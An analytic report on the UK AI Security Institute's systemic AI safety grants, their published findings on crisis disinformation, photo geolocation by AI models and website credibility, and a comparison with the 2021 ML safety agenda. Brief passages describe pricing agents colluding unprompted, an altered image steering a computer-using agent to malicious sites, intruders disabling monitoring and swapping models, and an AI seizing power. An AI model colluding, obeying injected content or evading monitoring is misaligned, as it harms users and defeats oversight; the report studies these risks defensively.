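The projects on interacting agents at Edinburgh and King's have a stronger claim to be systemic than their titles suggest. For example, two online shops might each use an AI agent to set prices. Whenever one agent cuts its price, the other follows and both shops earn less. Over many rounds, each agent may learn to keep its price high for as long as the other does, even though nobody told them to collude. A tester who examined either agent alone might find nothing wrong with it.

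Games let researchers repeat situations like this many times and change one rule at a time. AISI describes the work as a study of how competition or collusion might arise "without designer intent". It had asked applicants what threats AI agents might pose that developers could not deal with before deployment, and collusion between different companies' agents is a good candidate.

But the institute had asked for tests of collusion in particular sectors of society, and a game is at best a simplified model of a sector. The Leeds project is closer because it studies agents in telecom networks. Whether a project fits the definition also depends on the remedy. Researchers who find that agents collude can retrain the agents, which is model safety, or change the rules of the market, for example by limiting how often prices can move. The Edinburgh project's title includes "Improving the Behaviour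 of AI Agents", which sounds more like retraining.

### Technical work outside the model

Not every technical project raises this problem. When a hospital sends a scan to an AI model on another company's computer, that company may be able to see the scan. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected area that the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of what software is running there, which the hospital can check before sending anything.

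Engineers usually try to secure such systems by minimizing the software that everyone has to trust. The Imperial team thinks that is not enough. c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference* describes an approach that also restricts which components can communicate and lets outsiders verify those restrictions. It builds on Arm CCA, a confidential computing technology from the chip designer Arm, and requires changes to the surrounding software, including the Linux operating system.

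None of this requires changing the AI model, so C3Infer easily satisfies the scope rule. It is less directly connected to society's resilience, because it immediately benefits organisations with data or models to protect.

The Coventry project has the opposite problem. If its remedy is better training data for self-driving vehicles, that looks much like the fine-tuning AISI had ruled out. The risk could still be systemic, because if several manufacturers relied on the same tool to generate their data, their vehicles could all fail in the same conditions.

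On a strict reading of the call, the Parity Model and Edinburgh's project on games don't seem to fit, and the operating-system project is borderline. All three fit much better with the objective AISI stated in 2025, of making AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale. AISI may have cared less about the definition's boundary once it had proposals to choose from.

### Which sectors had an award?

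Eight of the ten sectors in the call plausibly match at least one funded project, if education is counted based on AISI's description. The two exceptions are "emergency services" and "food, water and energy". Even for these, the Turing's work on security incidents could help the police prepare for disinformation, and the high-hazard industries in SAFEHAZ may include energy sites.

There are clearer gaps within the sectors. CLIO covers healthcare, but no title mentions biosecurity, for which the AI Security Institute had suggested tools to screen synthetic DNA and identify pathogens early. No title mentions insurance either, though the call included it both as a sector and as a way to put a price on AI risk. The labour projects are about safety and skills at work, but the call also covered how to encourage AI that makes workers more valuable.

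The most surprising gap is in cyber defence. One of the three examples that Research Connect reported from the May 2024 notice was protecting energy or healthcare systems from an AI-enabled attack, but no funded project's title describes such work.

However, titles are weak evidence of what a project leaves out. None of the titles mention education, but AISI lists it among the domains covered. A project on incidents or high-hazard sites could also produce methods useful in sectors its title doesn't mention.

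Some gaps were probably unavoidable, because AISI had only about twenty grants to give and had to choose from the proposals it received. The Oxford Department of Engineering Science called the announcement a "national strategy", which may suggest more control over the choice of topics than AISI had. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI turned down good proposals on biosecurity and insurance or never received any.

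### Who received the grants

Universities lead seventeen of the twenty projects. Oxford leads three, Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, and ten other universities lead one each. Sixteen projects have a lead organisation in England, three in Scotland, one in Northern Ireland and none in Wales.

The other three leads are the Turing, the Health and Safety Executive and Newton's Tree, a health technology company and the only business leading a project. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics are partners in the King's project on workers' skills, and Emlyn Square is working with the Health and Safety Executive.

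At least one grant started on time. The University of East Anglia lists BRA(AI)N as running from 5 February 2025, the start date in the call, to 31 March 2026. That is almost fourteen months, somewhat longer than the planned year. The project began about two months before AISI announced it.

The Health and Safety Executive is Britain's regulator for workplace safety, so unlike most of the other teams, it could put its findings into its own guidance and inspections without having to persuade somebody else to act. Nine projects are meant to change a workplace, profession or public service, yet AISI's list of organisations includes no hospital, court, bank, school or local council. Such organisations may have taken part informally, but none shares formal responsibility for a project.

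## What have the funded projects found?

At least three of the twenty projects have led to substantial publications. Researchers at The Alan Turing Institute studied how people used AI to spread false or inflammatory content after attacks, riots and military clashes. A Southampton-led team measured how well AI models can tell where a photograph was taken. A group from Oxford and Montreal built a dataset for predicting which websites are credible.

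The Turing team says its work came from the AISI grant. The other two projects' papers are linked to their grants less directly, but each lists all three project leaders as authors and covers the subject AISI had agreed to fund.

### AI-generated content after attacks and riots

The Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied what AI adds to the false information that spreads after a crisis, and what the government and technology companies should do about it. In *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, Stockwell (2025) said that the study came under the systemic safety grants and gave some early findings. The full report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, followed in February 2026. According to DI's *AI kontra dezinformacja*, an article on a Polish news site, Sam Stockwell wrote the report with Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald.

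The researchers reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident to see how AI-driven threats could develop in real time. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they identified at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025 in which such threats played a role.

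*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), an article about the research, traces false content from the people who make it, through the accounts and websites that spread it, to the chatbots that repeat it. Such content has become quick and cheap to make. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in late 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image had more than 10 million views and fed a conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had arranged the attack.

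People sometimes make such content without meaning to deceive. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, the FBI released blurry photographs of a suspect, and people used AI tools to sharpen them. These tools can't recover details the camera never recorded, so they fill in plausible ones. Some of the sharpened pictures changed the shape of the man's face and the look of his shirt, which could have led the public to accuse somebody else.

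People can spread a story through networks of fake accounts, or through websites that turn trending topics into news articles with little human editing. In 2025 a driver hit a crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade. Stockwell reports that 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, which appeared to be chasing advertising revenue. Inauthentic accounts don't necessarily use AI.

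When people ask a chatbot about an event that began an hour ago, it has no training data on the event, so it searches the web, where the most prominent posts may be false or AI-generated. If it repeats these posts in a confident answer, they gain credibility. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, identified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the Kirk shooting, it named an innocent person as the killer. Stockwell found that Grok had also identified AI-generated videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities as real, while residents were trying to find out which areas were safe.

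#### How much difference did AI make?

One case is Southport, England, where a 17-year-old murdered three girls in July 2024. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online before the facts were public. Days of riots followed, in which rioters attacked migrants and injured police officers. In the first 24 hours, people were sharing songs and cartoons that showed signs of AI generation, some of which encouraged violence.

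Stockwell traces the false information about the suspect to Channel3Now, one of the websites that repackage trending topics as news. Its operator had set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. AI may therefore have helped to write the story, but a person could have written the same rumour quickly without it. CETaS also cites an analysis of the riots in which xenophobic AI-generated material with violent themes was three times more likely to be viewed than content not made with AI. Violent material may attract more views however it is made, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the violence.

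The list of 15 crises has a similar weakness. The researchers chose these crises because AI threats had played a role in them, so the list shows that the problem exists in several countries and kinds of emergency, but not that AI made any of them worse. Showing that would require comparing them with similar crises without AI content, or estimating in some other way how many people would have believed the rumours anyway.

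Other figures suggest that AI's share of the problem was small in 2024 and has grown since. DI cites monitoring of the June 2024 European elections, in which AI tools accounted for only 4–5% of the disinformation detected. *What's the harm?*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, found that 24% of the fact checks Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 involved confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8% a year earlier. (AISI funded this study through its Challenge Fund, so it isn't one of the twenty projects.) The two sets of figures cover different countries and kinds of claim, and fact checkers choose what to check, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the trend.

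Full Fact also tried to separate harmful fakes from the rest. The researchers took 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content and asked three questions about each:

- Does it leave people with a substantially false belief?
- Would enough people believe it to bring about a specific consequence?
- Could those people act on it, and would they want to?

Only 46 of the 112 (41%) passed all three tests. More than half of the pieces with over a million views had little potential for specific harm, while a fake video of an MP defecting to Reform UK had far fewer views but still came up in Prime Minister's Questions. The study assessed the fakes' potential effects, not their actual ones, but it is a useful check on CETaS's findings because it started with the content rather than a list of crises. Most of the possible harm it identified would come through slow changes in people's attitudes, which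 a crisis plan would do little to address.

#### What the government and platforms could do

CETaS wants the government to have a response strategy specifically for AI in a crisis. Officials would watch a set of indicators, perhaps including the number of fake videos in circulation, and step up their response when these passed agreed thresholds. AI companies would share data with the government under a formal arrangement. Horton adds that the researchers want chatbots to show prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events. They also want Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look into the money people make from AI-enabled disinformation.

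The advertising proposal follows well from the evidence. If some of the accounts that spread rumours after the Liverpool crash did so for revenue, a platform could reduce that incentive by withholding payment for posts about a live emergency. It wouldn't have to decide which posts were true, and it could release the money later to accounts that had behaved properly.

The warnings would be easy to add, but people may learn to ignore them, as they ignore cookie notices. A chatbot could instead decline to name a suspect until the police had done so. That would have prevented Grok's accusation after the Kirk shooting, but it would also withhold some correct answers.

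CETaS also hopes that chatbots could pass on accurate information from authoritative sources. But a chatbot that simply trusted officials would have repeated AI-generated content that CETaS describes in its own work on the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Iran's Supreme Leader posted an AI-generated picture of missile strikes that had over 6 million views, and Israel's foreign minister shared an AI-generated video that made the bombing of a Tehran prison look far more precise than it was.

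The most promising remedy may be for police to release facts about a suspect quickly, which doesn't involve AI. After the Liverpool crash, Merseyside Police quickly described the suspect as a 53-year-old white British man. In August 2025, CETaS concluded that this had helped to prevent unrest, according to *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK*, a news story archived by News Sniffer. CETaS may have done this analysis outside the AISI project, but it addresses the same question. A parliamentary inquiry had found that the lack of facts about the Southport suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow".

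Comparing Southport with Liverpool may make early disclosure look more effective than it is, because the two crimes were different and in Liverpool the truth happened to contradict the rumour. If the driver had been an asylum seeker, a prompt and accurate statement might not have calmed anyone. The comparison still gives police forces a practical reason to decide in advance what they can lawfully release about a suspect and how quickly.

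### Finding the place in a photograph

Working out where a stranger's social media photo was taken used to require patience or specialist knowledge. PRIV-LOC, the Southampton project, studied how far general-purpose AI models have changed that. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models that can answer questions about images.

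Earlier software for this task usually either searched a large database of photographs with known locations for the closest match, or divided the globe into cells and learned to assign each image to one. Both methods need a system built for the purpose. The models in this study learned to recognise places as a by-product of their general training, and anyone with an internet connection can ask many of them where a photograph was taken.

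The researchers used four sets of photographs. Two came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 237 and 3,000 images, and a third was a random sample of 500 street views from around the world. The fourth, GPTGeoChat, resembles what people post on social media. About half of its images come from the United States, and roughly 85% contain text, such as a shop sign.

The team removed the metadata, the hidden information in an image file that can include its coordinates, so the models had only the picture to go on. A standard prompt asked each model to guess the country, city, neighbourhood and exact location, explain its reasoning and give a latitude and longitude. The main measure was the share of guesses that fell within a given distance of the true location. These are the results for six of the models:

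| Model | Social-media-style images, within 1 km | 3,000 Flickr images, within 1 km | Street views, within 100 km | Correct country, average of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 74.1% |
| o3 | 37% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 65.7% |
| IDEFICS 80B | 5% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 70.1% |

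The models did best on social-media-style images, which matter most for privacy. GPT-4.1 located 61% of these to within a kilometre, but located fewer than one in eight of the street views to within even 100 km. A random stretch of road offers few clues, while a holiday photo may include a landmark or the name of a café. Grainge and colleagues think the models' training data also explains part of the difference. If so, the privacy risk is greater for people who live in places that often appear in online photographs.

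Several photographs together may reveal more about where someone lives than a single one. Suppose somebody posts five pictures taken near their home, and a model has a 61% chance of placing each within a kilometre. If the chances were independent, the model would place at least two correctly about 92% of the time. A stalker wouldn't know which guesses to trust, but two in the same neighbourhood would be a strong hint. In reality the chances aren't independent, because pictures of the same quiet street may all be equally hard to place.

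#### How reliable are the numbers?

The headline figure, GPT-4.1's 61% on GPTGeoChat, is probably based on only about 100 of the dataset's 1,000 images. Every score on GPTGeoChat is a whole percentage, whereas the street-view scores are all multiples of 0.2%, as they must be with 500 images. If the team did use about 100 images, the margin of error on the 61% is about ten percentage points either way. The broad finding would still hold, but the ranking of the best models would be unreliable.

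Some of the low scores look like technical faults. Two of Google's Gemma models have identical results in every column. A large Llama model from Meta placed 14.8% of one set of Flickr images within a kilometre but none of the social-media-style images. A smaller Llama model placed 8% of the latter. A developer who took these low scores as proof that a model protects privacy could be badly mistaken.

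The country scores also appear to leave out images that a model failed to answer. IDEFICS scored 70% for countries but seems to have given no usable answer for about three-quarters of the images, which is possible only if those images weren't counted. o3 has the highest country score but seems to have failed to answer about a third of the time, so its score would also cover only the images it answered. If o3 refused to answer, that protected privacy, but an answer in the wrong format would still have revealed to a human reader where the picture came from.

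In other ways the study may underestimate the danger. The models answered a standard prompt, while a stalker could ask follow-up questions or add what they already knew about the victim. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Grainge and colleagues expected later ones to be more precise.

#### What could protect people?

Deleting the metadata from uploaded photographs isn't enough to hide where they were taken, since the models in this study never had it. A social network could warn users when a picture contains a street sign or the front of a house, and offer to blur it. It could also delay posting holiday photographs until the user has left, which wouldn't hide the location but would make it less useful to anyone trying to follow the user.

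Developers could train their models to give only the country when a photograph shows a private person, although AISI would probably have classed this as model safety. The training also wouldn't change copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded to run on their own computers. One open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, placed 36% of the social-media-style images within a kilometre. A data protection regulator could still ask large developers to measure and publish how precisely their models locate people, because the test is fairly cheap to repeat.

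Another option is to change the photograph itself. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which cites the Southampton study, uses a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, to make it harder to tell where a picture was taken. This works whichever model a stalker uses, but it can't help with photographs that are already online, and a method that defeats today's models may fail against later ones.

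Grainge and colleagues also take a sociotechnical view of the risk and argue that privacy limits the power of those who deploy surveillance technology. On this view, a government agency that used the models to locate protesters would be a problem even if it never made a mistake. Greater accuracy would make the problem worse, so accuracy tests alone can't determine how much of this ability society should accept.

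### Predicting which websites are credible

Fact checkers usually judge one claim at a time, but a website can publish false claims faster than anybody can check them. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore rate the website, on the idea that its text, the sites it links to and the way those links change over time are all evidence of whether to trust it. The paper comes from the Oxford and Montreal project on information veracity, and the group presented it at a data-mining conference in August 2026.

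The researchers began with Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web every month. They turned each month's copy into a network of websites connected by their links to one another, and added text from the sites' pages. The dataset covers eight months, and the paper concentrates on October to December 2024, around the American elections. The network for each of those months has between 45 and 51 million websites and at least a billion links.

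A model can use such a network by combining a numerical description of each site's text with the descriptions of the sites connected to it. If a health site reads well but mostly exchanges links with known sources of false cures, those links can lower its score. Propagandists may find it easier to write a convincing article, especially with language models, than to persuade respected sites to link to it. But they can buy links or build hundreds of sites that link to one another.

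For the main test, the team used 11,520 news sites already rated by six expert sources, whose ratings were combined into a single score from 0 to 1. Models trained on text, links and changes over time missed the experts' score by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for existing methods. If the experts gave a site 0.70, a typical prediction would be about 0.59 or 0.81. That is accurate enough to tell a serious newspaper from a hoax site, but not to rank two newspapers.

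The scores treated as correct here are expert opinions. If the six sources share a bias, for example against small or foreign outlets, a model trained on their scores will learn it and apply it to millions of sites that no expert has looked at.

A second test asked for a yes-or-no answer on a much larger set of 662,575 websites, and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. This result provides much weaker evidence about misinformation than the first, because about 98% of the sites come from collections on phishing (the use of fake websites to steal passwords and the like) and fewer than 1% from collections on misinformation. A model could reach 85% by learning to detect phishing without learning anything about false news. The old figure of 56% was also barely better than the 53% that a model would get by always guessing the more common label.

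Kondrup and colleagues have published the data, the code and a software package for looking up websites, so others can build on the work without repeating the most expensive part. For example, a search engine could show the score next to each result. An AI agent could check the score before repeating a story, which would have helped Grok after the Kirk shooting. But a low score could become hard to escape, because a site that platforms hide will attract fewer links from good sites. Anyone using the scores this way would need to let website owners see and appeal them.

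Monthly data would also be of limited use in the first hours of a crisis. A website set up last week to publish rumours has few links and hardly any history. Ratings would have helped against Channel3Now only if it already had a poor score before the Southport murders. It may be safest to treat a new site's lack of a record as a warning, though that would also penalise honest new sites.

### Computer-using agents, workplaces and hospitals

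Four other projects have some public record, but no clear findings of their own. The Oxford team led by Adel Bibi set out to study the safety of agents that operate a computer for their users. *MIP against Agent* (2025), which addresses this problem, shows that an attacker can alter an image so that an agent that sees it on the screen takes harmful actions, such as opening a malicious website. It also suggests a defence that companies could add today, in which the agent checks whether its next action fits the user's request.

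The work appeared in March 2025, only weeks after the grants were due to start, so most of it must have been finished before AISI money could have paid for it. It may have influenced the project, but it is not good evidence of what the grant achieved.

The workplace project, WAIS, is developing a way for employees to monitor the risks of AI in their own workplaces. Digital Environment Research Institute's *Claudine Tinsman*, the profile of a researcher on the team at Queen Mary University of London, describes this work with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress. A warehouse worker may notice long before a manager does that a scheduling system sets impossible targets. Only a trial could show whether a union representative with such a framework would spot more problems or get them fixed sooner.

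CLIO concerns "ambient scribes", which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical notes. Francesca Tabor's *The Intelligence Layer*, a web page presenting the ideas of the health technology company Newton's Tree, describes CLIO as a national project to assess how safe language models are in this role. The page is not a strong source, since its name for the project differs slightly from AISI's.

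A scribe that invents a symptom or leaves out an allergy could do serious harm, and a busy doctor may not read the draft closely. The same page describes the company's separate monitoring system, which tracks data quality, changes in the AI's output and changes in how people use it. Tracking use is important for scribes because, if a hospital's doctors correct fewer drafts each month, the drafts could be improving or the doctors could have stopped checking them.

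Carl Macrae, who leads the Nottingham project on AI incidents, had argued before the grant that AI safety should learn from air-crash investigators. Macrae's *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* gives the example of a biased diagnostic system, which could affect many patients. One hospital would struggle to notice the pattern by itself, just as one airline may see only one case of a fault that affects a whole type of aircraft. The grant was to work out how to investigate AI incidents in practice, which is harder than in aviation if nobody has recorded what the AI did.

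No published findings turned up for WAIS, CLIO or the Nottingham project, though they may have findings that aren't public. Academic papers often appear a year or more after the research, and the teams also owed AISI a final report, which may never be published.

The remaining thirteen projects may also have published results, so the three main studies are not a full measure of phase 1. The thirteen are:

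- **Institutions and work:** AEGIS, BRA(AI)N, Evolving Human-AI Competencies, Guiding the boots on the ground, SAFEHAZ and the Ulster project on judicial decisions
- **Technology in use:** C3Infer, the Parity Model, WearAI, the Coventry project on synthetic data, and the projects on interacting agents at Edinburgh, King's and Leeds

### Were these tests of a remedy?

When it announced the awards, AISI said the projects would help to shape "practical interventions". Most of the published work comes before that stage. The Southampton team measured what AI models can do to people's privacy. CETaS collected cases, described how they unfolded and proposed remedies. Kondrup and colleagues went furthest by building and testing a tool that could form part of a remedy, though they tested it only against existing ratings of websites. Their main results don't show whether people or AI agents would make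 better judgements with its scores.

A test from outside the programme is a better model for such work. DebunkBot is a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories they believe in. Stockwell reports that in a test with 2,000 believers, a conversation with it reduced their confidence in the theory by 20%, and some of the effect lasted for two months. CETaS had no comparable measurement of how its own proposals would change people's beliefs. DebunkBot's results might not carry over to a crisis, because it draws on extensive knowledge of its subjects, and nobody has such knowledge about an attack that happened an hour ago.

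Usage figures are a poor substitute for such a test. CETaS recommends that platforms look at services such as the fact-checking chatbot in LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, which handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. People clearly wanted the service, but the number of submissions doesn't show how many users changed their minds, or whether those who asked were already the most sceptical.

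One-year seed grants left little room for trials in a police force or on a social network, but some of the teams' ideas would be cheap to test. A chatbot company could show a warning to half of the users who ask about a breaking story, then compare how many in each group later share a false claim. A social network could do the same with a notice about street signs in photographs. Both experiments would need a large technology company to cooperate, and AISI listed no such company among the organisations for the twenty projects.

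## How does this differ from the academic idea of 2021?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) listed problems for machine learning (ML) researchers to work on, one of which was later named "systemic safety". For that problem, the paper proposed using ML to make the world around AI systems more secure and better governed. AISI, which announced its grants more than two years later, wanted to protect that world from AI. The two aims overlap, but they lead to different research.

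### Four problem areas and a change of name

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt worked at UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. They defined ML safety as ML research that makes the adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on events that are rare but extreme. They divided it into four areas:

- **Robustness:** building models that withstand attacks and extreme events.
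- **Monitoring:** detecting misuse, finding hidden abilities in models and helping people know when to trust a model's output.
- **Alignment:** building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- **External safety:** using ML to reduce risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyber attacks.

Robustness, monitoring and alignment mostly concern the model itself, so most of that research would have been outside the scope of AISI's grants. Only external safety resembles what AISI funded.

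The idea goes back to 2021, but the name "Systemic Safety" first appears in the fourth version of the paper, from April 2022. The first three versions, from September to December 2021, call the area "External Safety". The research under the heading hardly changed with the new name. The old name was arguably more exact, because the area covers things outside an AI system that could make the system dangerous.

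Hendrycks and colleagues compare their four areas to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If each slice independently stopped 90% of hazards, one hazard in 10,000 would get past all four. They call the picture highly simplified, and one reason is that a hole in external safety, such as weak cyber security, can open holes in the other slices. An intruder who takes over the computer running a model could switch off the monitoring and replace a well-behaved model with a harmful one.

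### Machine learning for cyberdefence

AI systems run alongside ordinary software. For example, a flaw in that software could let an attacker take control of a fleet of self-driving lorries, even if the model driving them works perfectly. Some models may also be too dangerous to let anyone copy, so they need to be kept on computers that thieves can't break into.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expected ML to help attackers. Hacking takes specialised skill, but a model trained for it could make that skill much less necessary. Defenders try to make an attack cost more than it is worth, which stops working if a model lets an attacker try many methods for almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of this risk speculative in 2021, but it was less so by May 2024, when AISI published its first test results.

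Researchers in 2021 proposed using ML to defend against cyberattacks. Some tools would spot attacks in progress by detecting intruders, people impersonating a legitimate user, or programs that send data over a network when they shouldn't. Others would read code to find flaws, feed a program unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks, and eventually write the repairs.

A third kind of tool would predict an attacker's next steps. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest judging its warnings by how early they come, how well the tool explains them, and their precision and recall. Recall is the share of real attacks the tool flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Both matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's network logs a million events a day, of which ten come from an intruder. A detector that flags nine of them, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless events,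 has a recall of 90%. But it also raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so its precision is below 1%, and the staff would soon ignore it.

Hendrycks and colleagues asked researchers to keep to techniques that are clearly defensive, which is easier with some of these tools than with others. Intrusion-detection software is of little use to intruders, except for practising how to avoid it. Software that finds flaws in code is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit them, although defenders have the advantage of being able to run it on their own code before they release it.

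### The Cold War argument

The other half of external safety is about decisions by governments and military commanders. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons are reliable, in that they do what their owners want and seldom go off by accident. Yet they became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe several times. A reliable technology carries out its owner's bad decisions as well as the good ones, so engineers could make AI systems perfectly dependable and still leave people in danger from the institutions that direct them.

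Some of the close calls did begin with faulty technology. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Better sensors would have helped, but the case also supports the main point, because Petrov's judgement about the warning prevented a disaster.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits some uses of AI much better than others. A nuclear weapon exists to destroy things, so a bad decision to use one is almost bound to be terrible. A hospital that makes bad decisions about a reliable scan-reading system will harm patients, but the harm will be far smaller than that of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues were thinking mainly of crises in which governments use ML in weapons, where the argument is strong.

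"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests two kinds of tool for decision makers. The first would assign probabilities to political, medical and industrial events over the next few months or years. A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers could test such a system on pivotal events from history, giving it only data from before each event.

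The second, an advisory system, would help leaders notice what they had overlooked by suggesting questions worth asking. It could find similar past situations, report how they usually ended, and list the people affected, the options and their trade-offs. In a crisis this might be more useful than a precise probability, because a leader who has not thought of a possibility won't ask a forecasting tool how likely it is.

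Such tools would be hardest to test on the events that matter most. If a type of crisis has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 61% chance that fifty years pass without one. If the yearly chance is 2%, there is still a 36% chance. Fifty years without a crisis would therefore be weak evidence about which of two forecasters had the better estimate, even if one estimate was twice the other.

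Leaders might also trust such a tool too much, or take bolder risks because they felt well informed, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. The first danger is close to what AISI later called systemic over-reliance and invited people to study. A government that followed the 2021 advice and consulted a forecasting model before every major decision would be a good subject for an AISI grant.

### The version for readers worried about existential risk

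Hendrycks later co-wrote a restatement of the agenda for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many readers worry about existential risk (human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects). He explains there that the original paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post probably shows his own motives more fully than the paper does, though not necessarily those of Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt.

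By then the area was called systemic safety, and it had three parts instead of two. Cyberdefence and better decisions remained. Cooperative AI, which the 2021 paper had mentioned only as something that might emerge, became a research area of its own. The post rates each part with one to three dots:

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
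| Better decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The case for cooperative AI starts from the expectation that there will be many AI agents with different owners. If one tried to seize power, the others might be able to stop it together, provided their combined power was greater. In this view, being the cleverest agent isn't enough to win, just as the person with the highest IQ doesn't rule the world. Hendrycks also lists the serious objection that agents which cooperate well may also collude well. He hopes to avoid this by giving agents a general disposition to help strangers, since collusion depends on a closed group and usually on secrecy.

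Research in every area also had to improve safety without making AI more capable in general, a test that AISI did not set its applicants in this form. The post recommends discouraging work on forecasting if it starts to make AI more capable in general. This could easily happen, since a critic quoted there calls prediction the essence of intelligence. AISI told applicants not to set out to improve the models themselves, which would rule out some of the same work. But AISI's reason was to separate systemic research from model safety, whereas the test in the post was meant to avoid bringing dangerous systems closer.

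### Two directions of harm

The two framings differ mainly in the direction of the harm. In the 2021 agenda, an insecure or turbulent world makes AI systems fail or lets somebody misdirect them, whereas in AISI's programme, AI harms a society that isn't ready for it.

| | External safety (2021) | AISI's systemic AI safety (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What it should protect | AI systems, and the way people handle them | Societies and their key infrastructure |
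| Main dangers | Insecure software, automated cyber attacks, rash decisions in a crisis | Misuse of AI, over-reliance on it, its failures, and its gradual effects on institutions |
| Means | ML tools | Technical tools, guidelines, monitoring, shared information, new forms of governance |
| Who does the research | Mostly ML researchers | Researchers in any field, with help from industry and charities |
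| Time horizon | Projects to begin within a few years, aimed partly at long-term risks | Risks over the next two to five years |

The methods differ partly because each group had different readers in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers, so they described work that such people could do. But they also call policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, and they acknowledge the limits of looking for a technical solution to everything. In its launch post, the AI Security Institute said it particularly valued teams that combined academics, industry and civil society.

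A researcher who starts with ML and then looks for uses for it will find the part of a problem that ML can help with, which may not be the most important part. AISI's approach avoids this mistake, but because it accepts almost any discipline and remedy, it is harder to say what the projects have in common or to compare their results.

The two agendas are closer on time horizon than their entries suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted work to start at once because most of the decisions that determine a system's safety come early in its development. They cite a report for the American defence department, which estimated that about 75% of the most critical decisions are made early, and the example of the internet, whose designers paid little attention to security and left others to spend decades patching it. AISI also wanted research to begin before more advanced models arrived. The agendas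 differ more in which risks count. A remote chance of a war between great powers is central to the forum version, while AISI asked applicants for risks they could plausibly expect within five years.

### An attack on a power grid

Hendrycks and colleagues name power grids among the physical infrastructure that a cyber attack could destroy. AISI's grants page lists energy grids, along with financial markets and healthcare, as systems in which deployed AI brings both benefits and risks.

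Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find a flaw in the software that a grid company's engineers use to operate substations remotely. On a January evening, the group breaks in and cuts the power to half a million homes. The government suspects a hostile neighbouring state, which denies involvement.

An ML researcher following the 2021 agenda could have helped at several points. Before the attack, a model that reads code might have found the flaw and written a repair. During the break-in, a detector could have flagged unusual activity on an engineer's account, or a control computer sending data to an unfamiliar address. A system that predicts an attack's next phase might have warned the company that an intruder mapping the network would soon try the switches. After the blackout, an advisory system could have shown ministers how often governments have blamed the wrong party for an attack,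 and a forecasting system could have estimated how the neighbour would respond to retaliation.

A team with a grant from AISI could have built some of the same tools, because the institute explicitly welcomed the use of frontier AI for defence. But it could also have started with the grid instead of the software. It could have investigated which other companies use the same remote-control system, whether they would all fail on the same night, and whether the grid company, its supplier or the regulator is responsible for the flaw. It could also have checked whether engineers can still operate the substations by hand and how long the local hospital can run on its generator. The remedies might include drills in manual operation, spare equipment, a duty to report break-ins, or a rule that substations must not all depend on one supplier.

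Neither group would have treated the attackers' AI model as part of this work. AISI would have measured the model's hacking ability under model safety, and Hendrycks and colleagues put the search for hazardous abilities under monitoring.

The two approaches differ most clearly on the ministers' decision about whether to retaliate against the neighbour. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to build tools for exactly this kind of choice. None of the ten sectors in AISI's call is defence or diplomacy, so an applicant who wanted to study that choice would have had to argue that it was in scope.

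The two would also measure success differently. AISI's goal is to keep the power on, whereas Hendrycks, in the forum post, treats a blackout mainly as the first step towards something worse. He argues that large automated attacks on infrastructure could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers. That conflict would push countries to develop devastating weapons, which could include weaponised AI.

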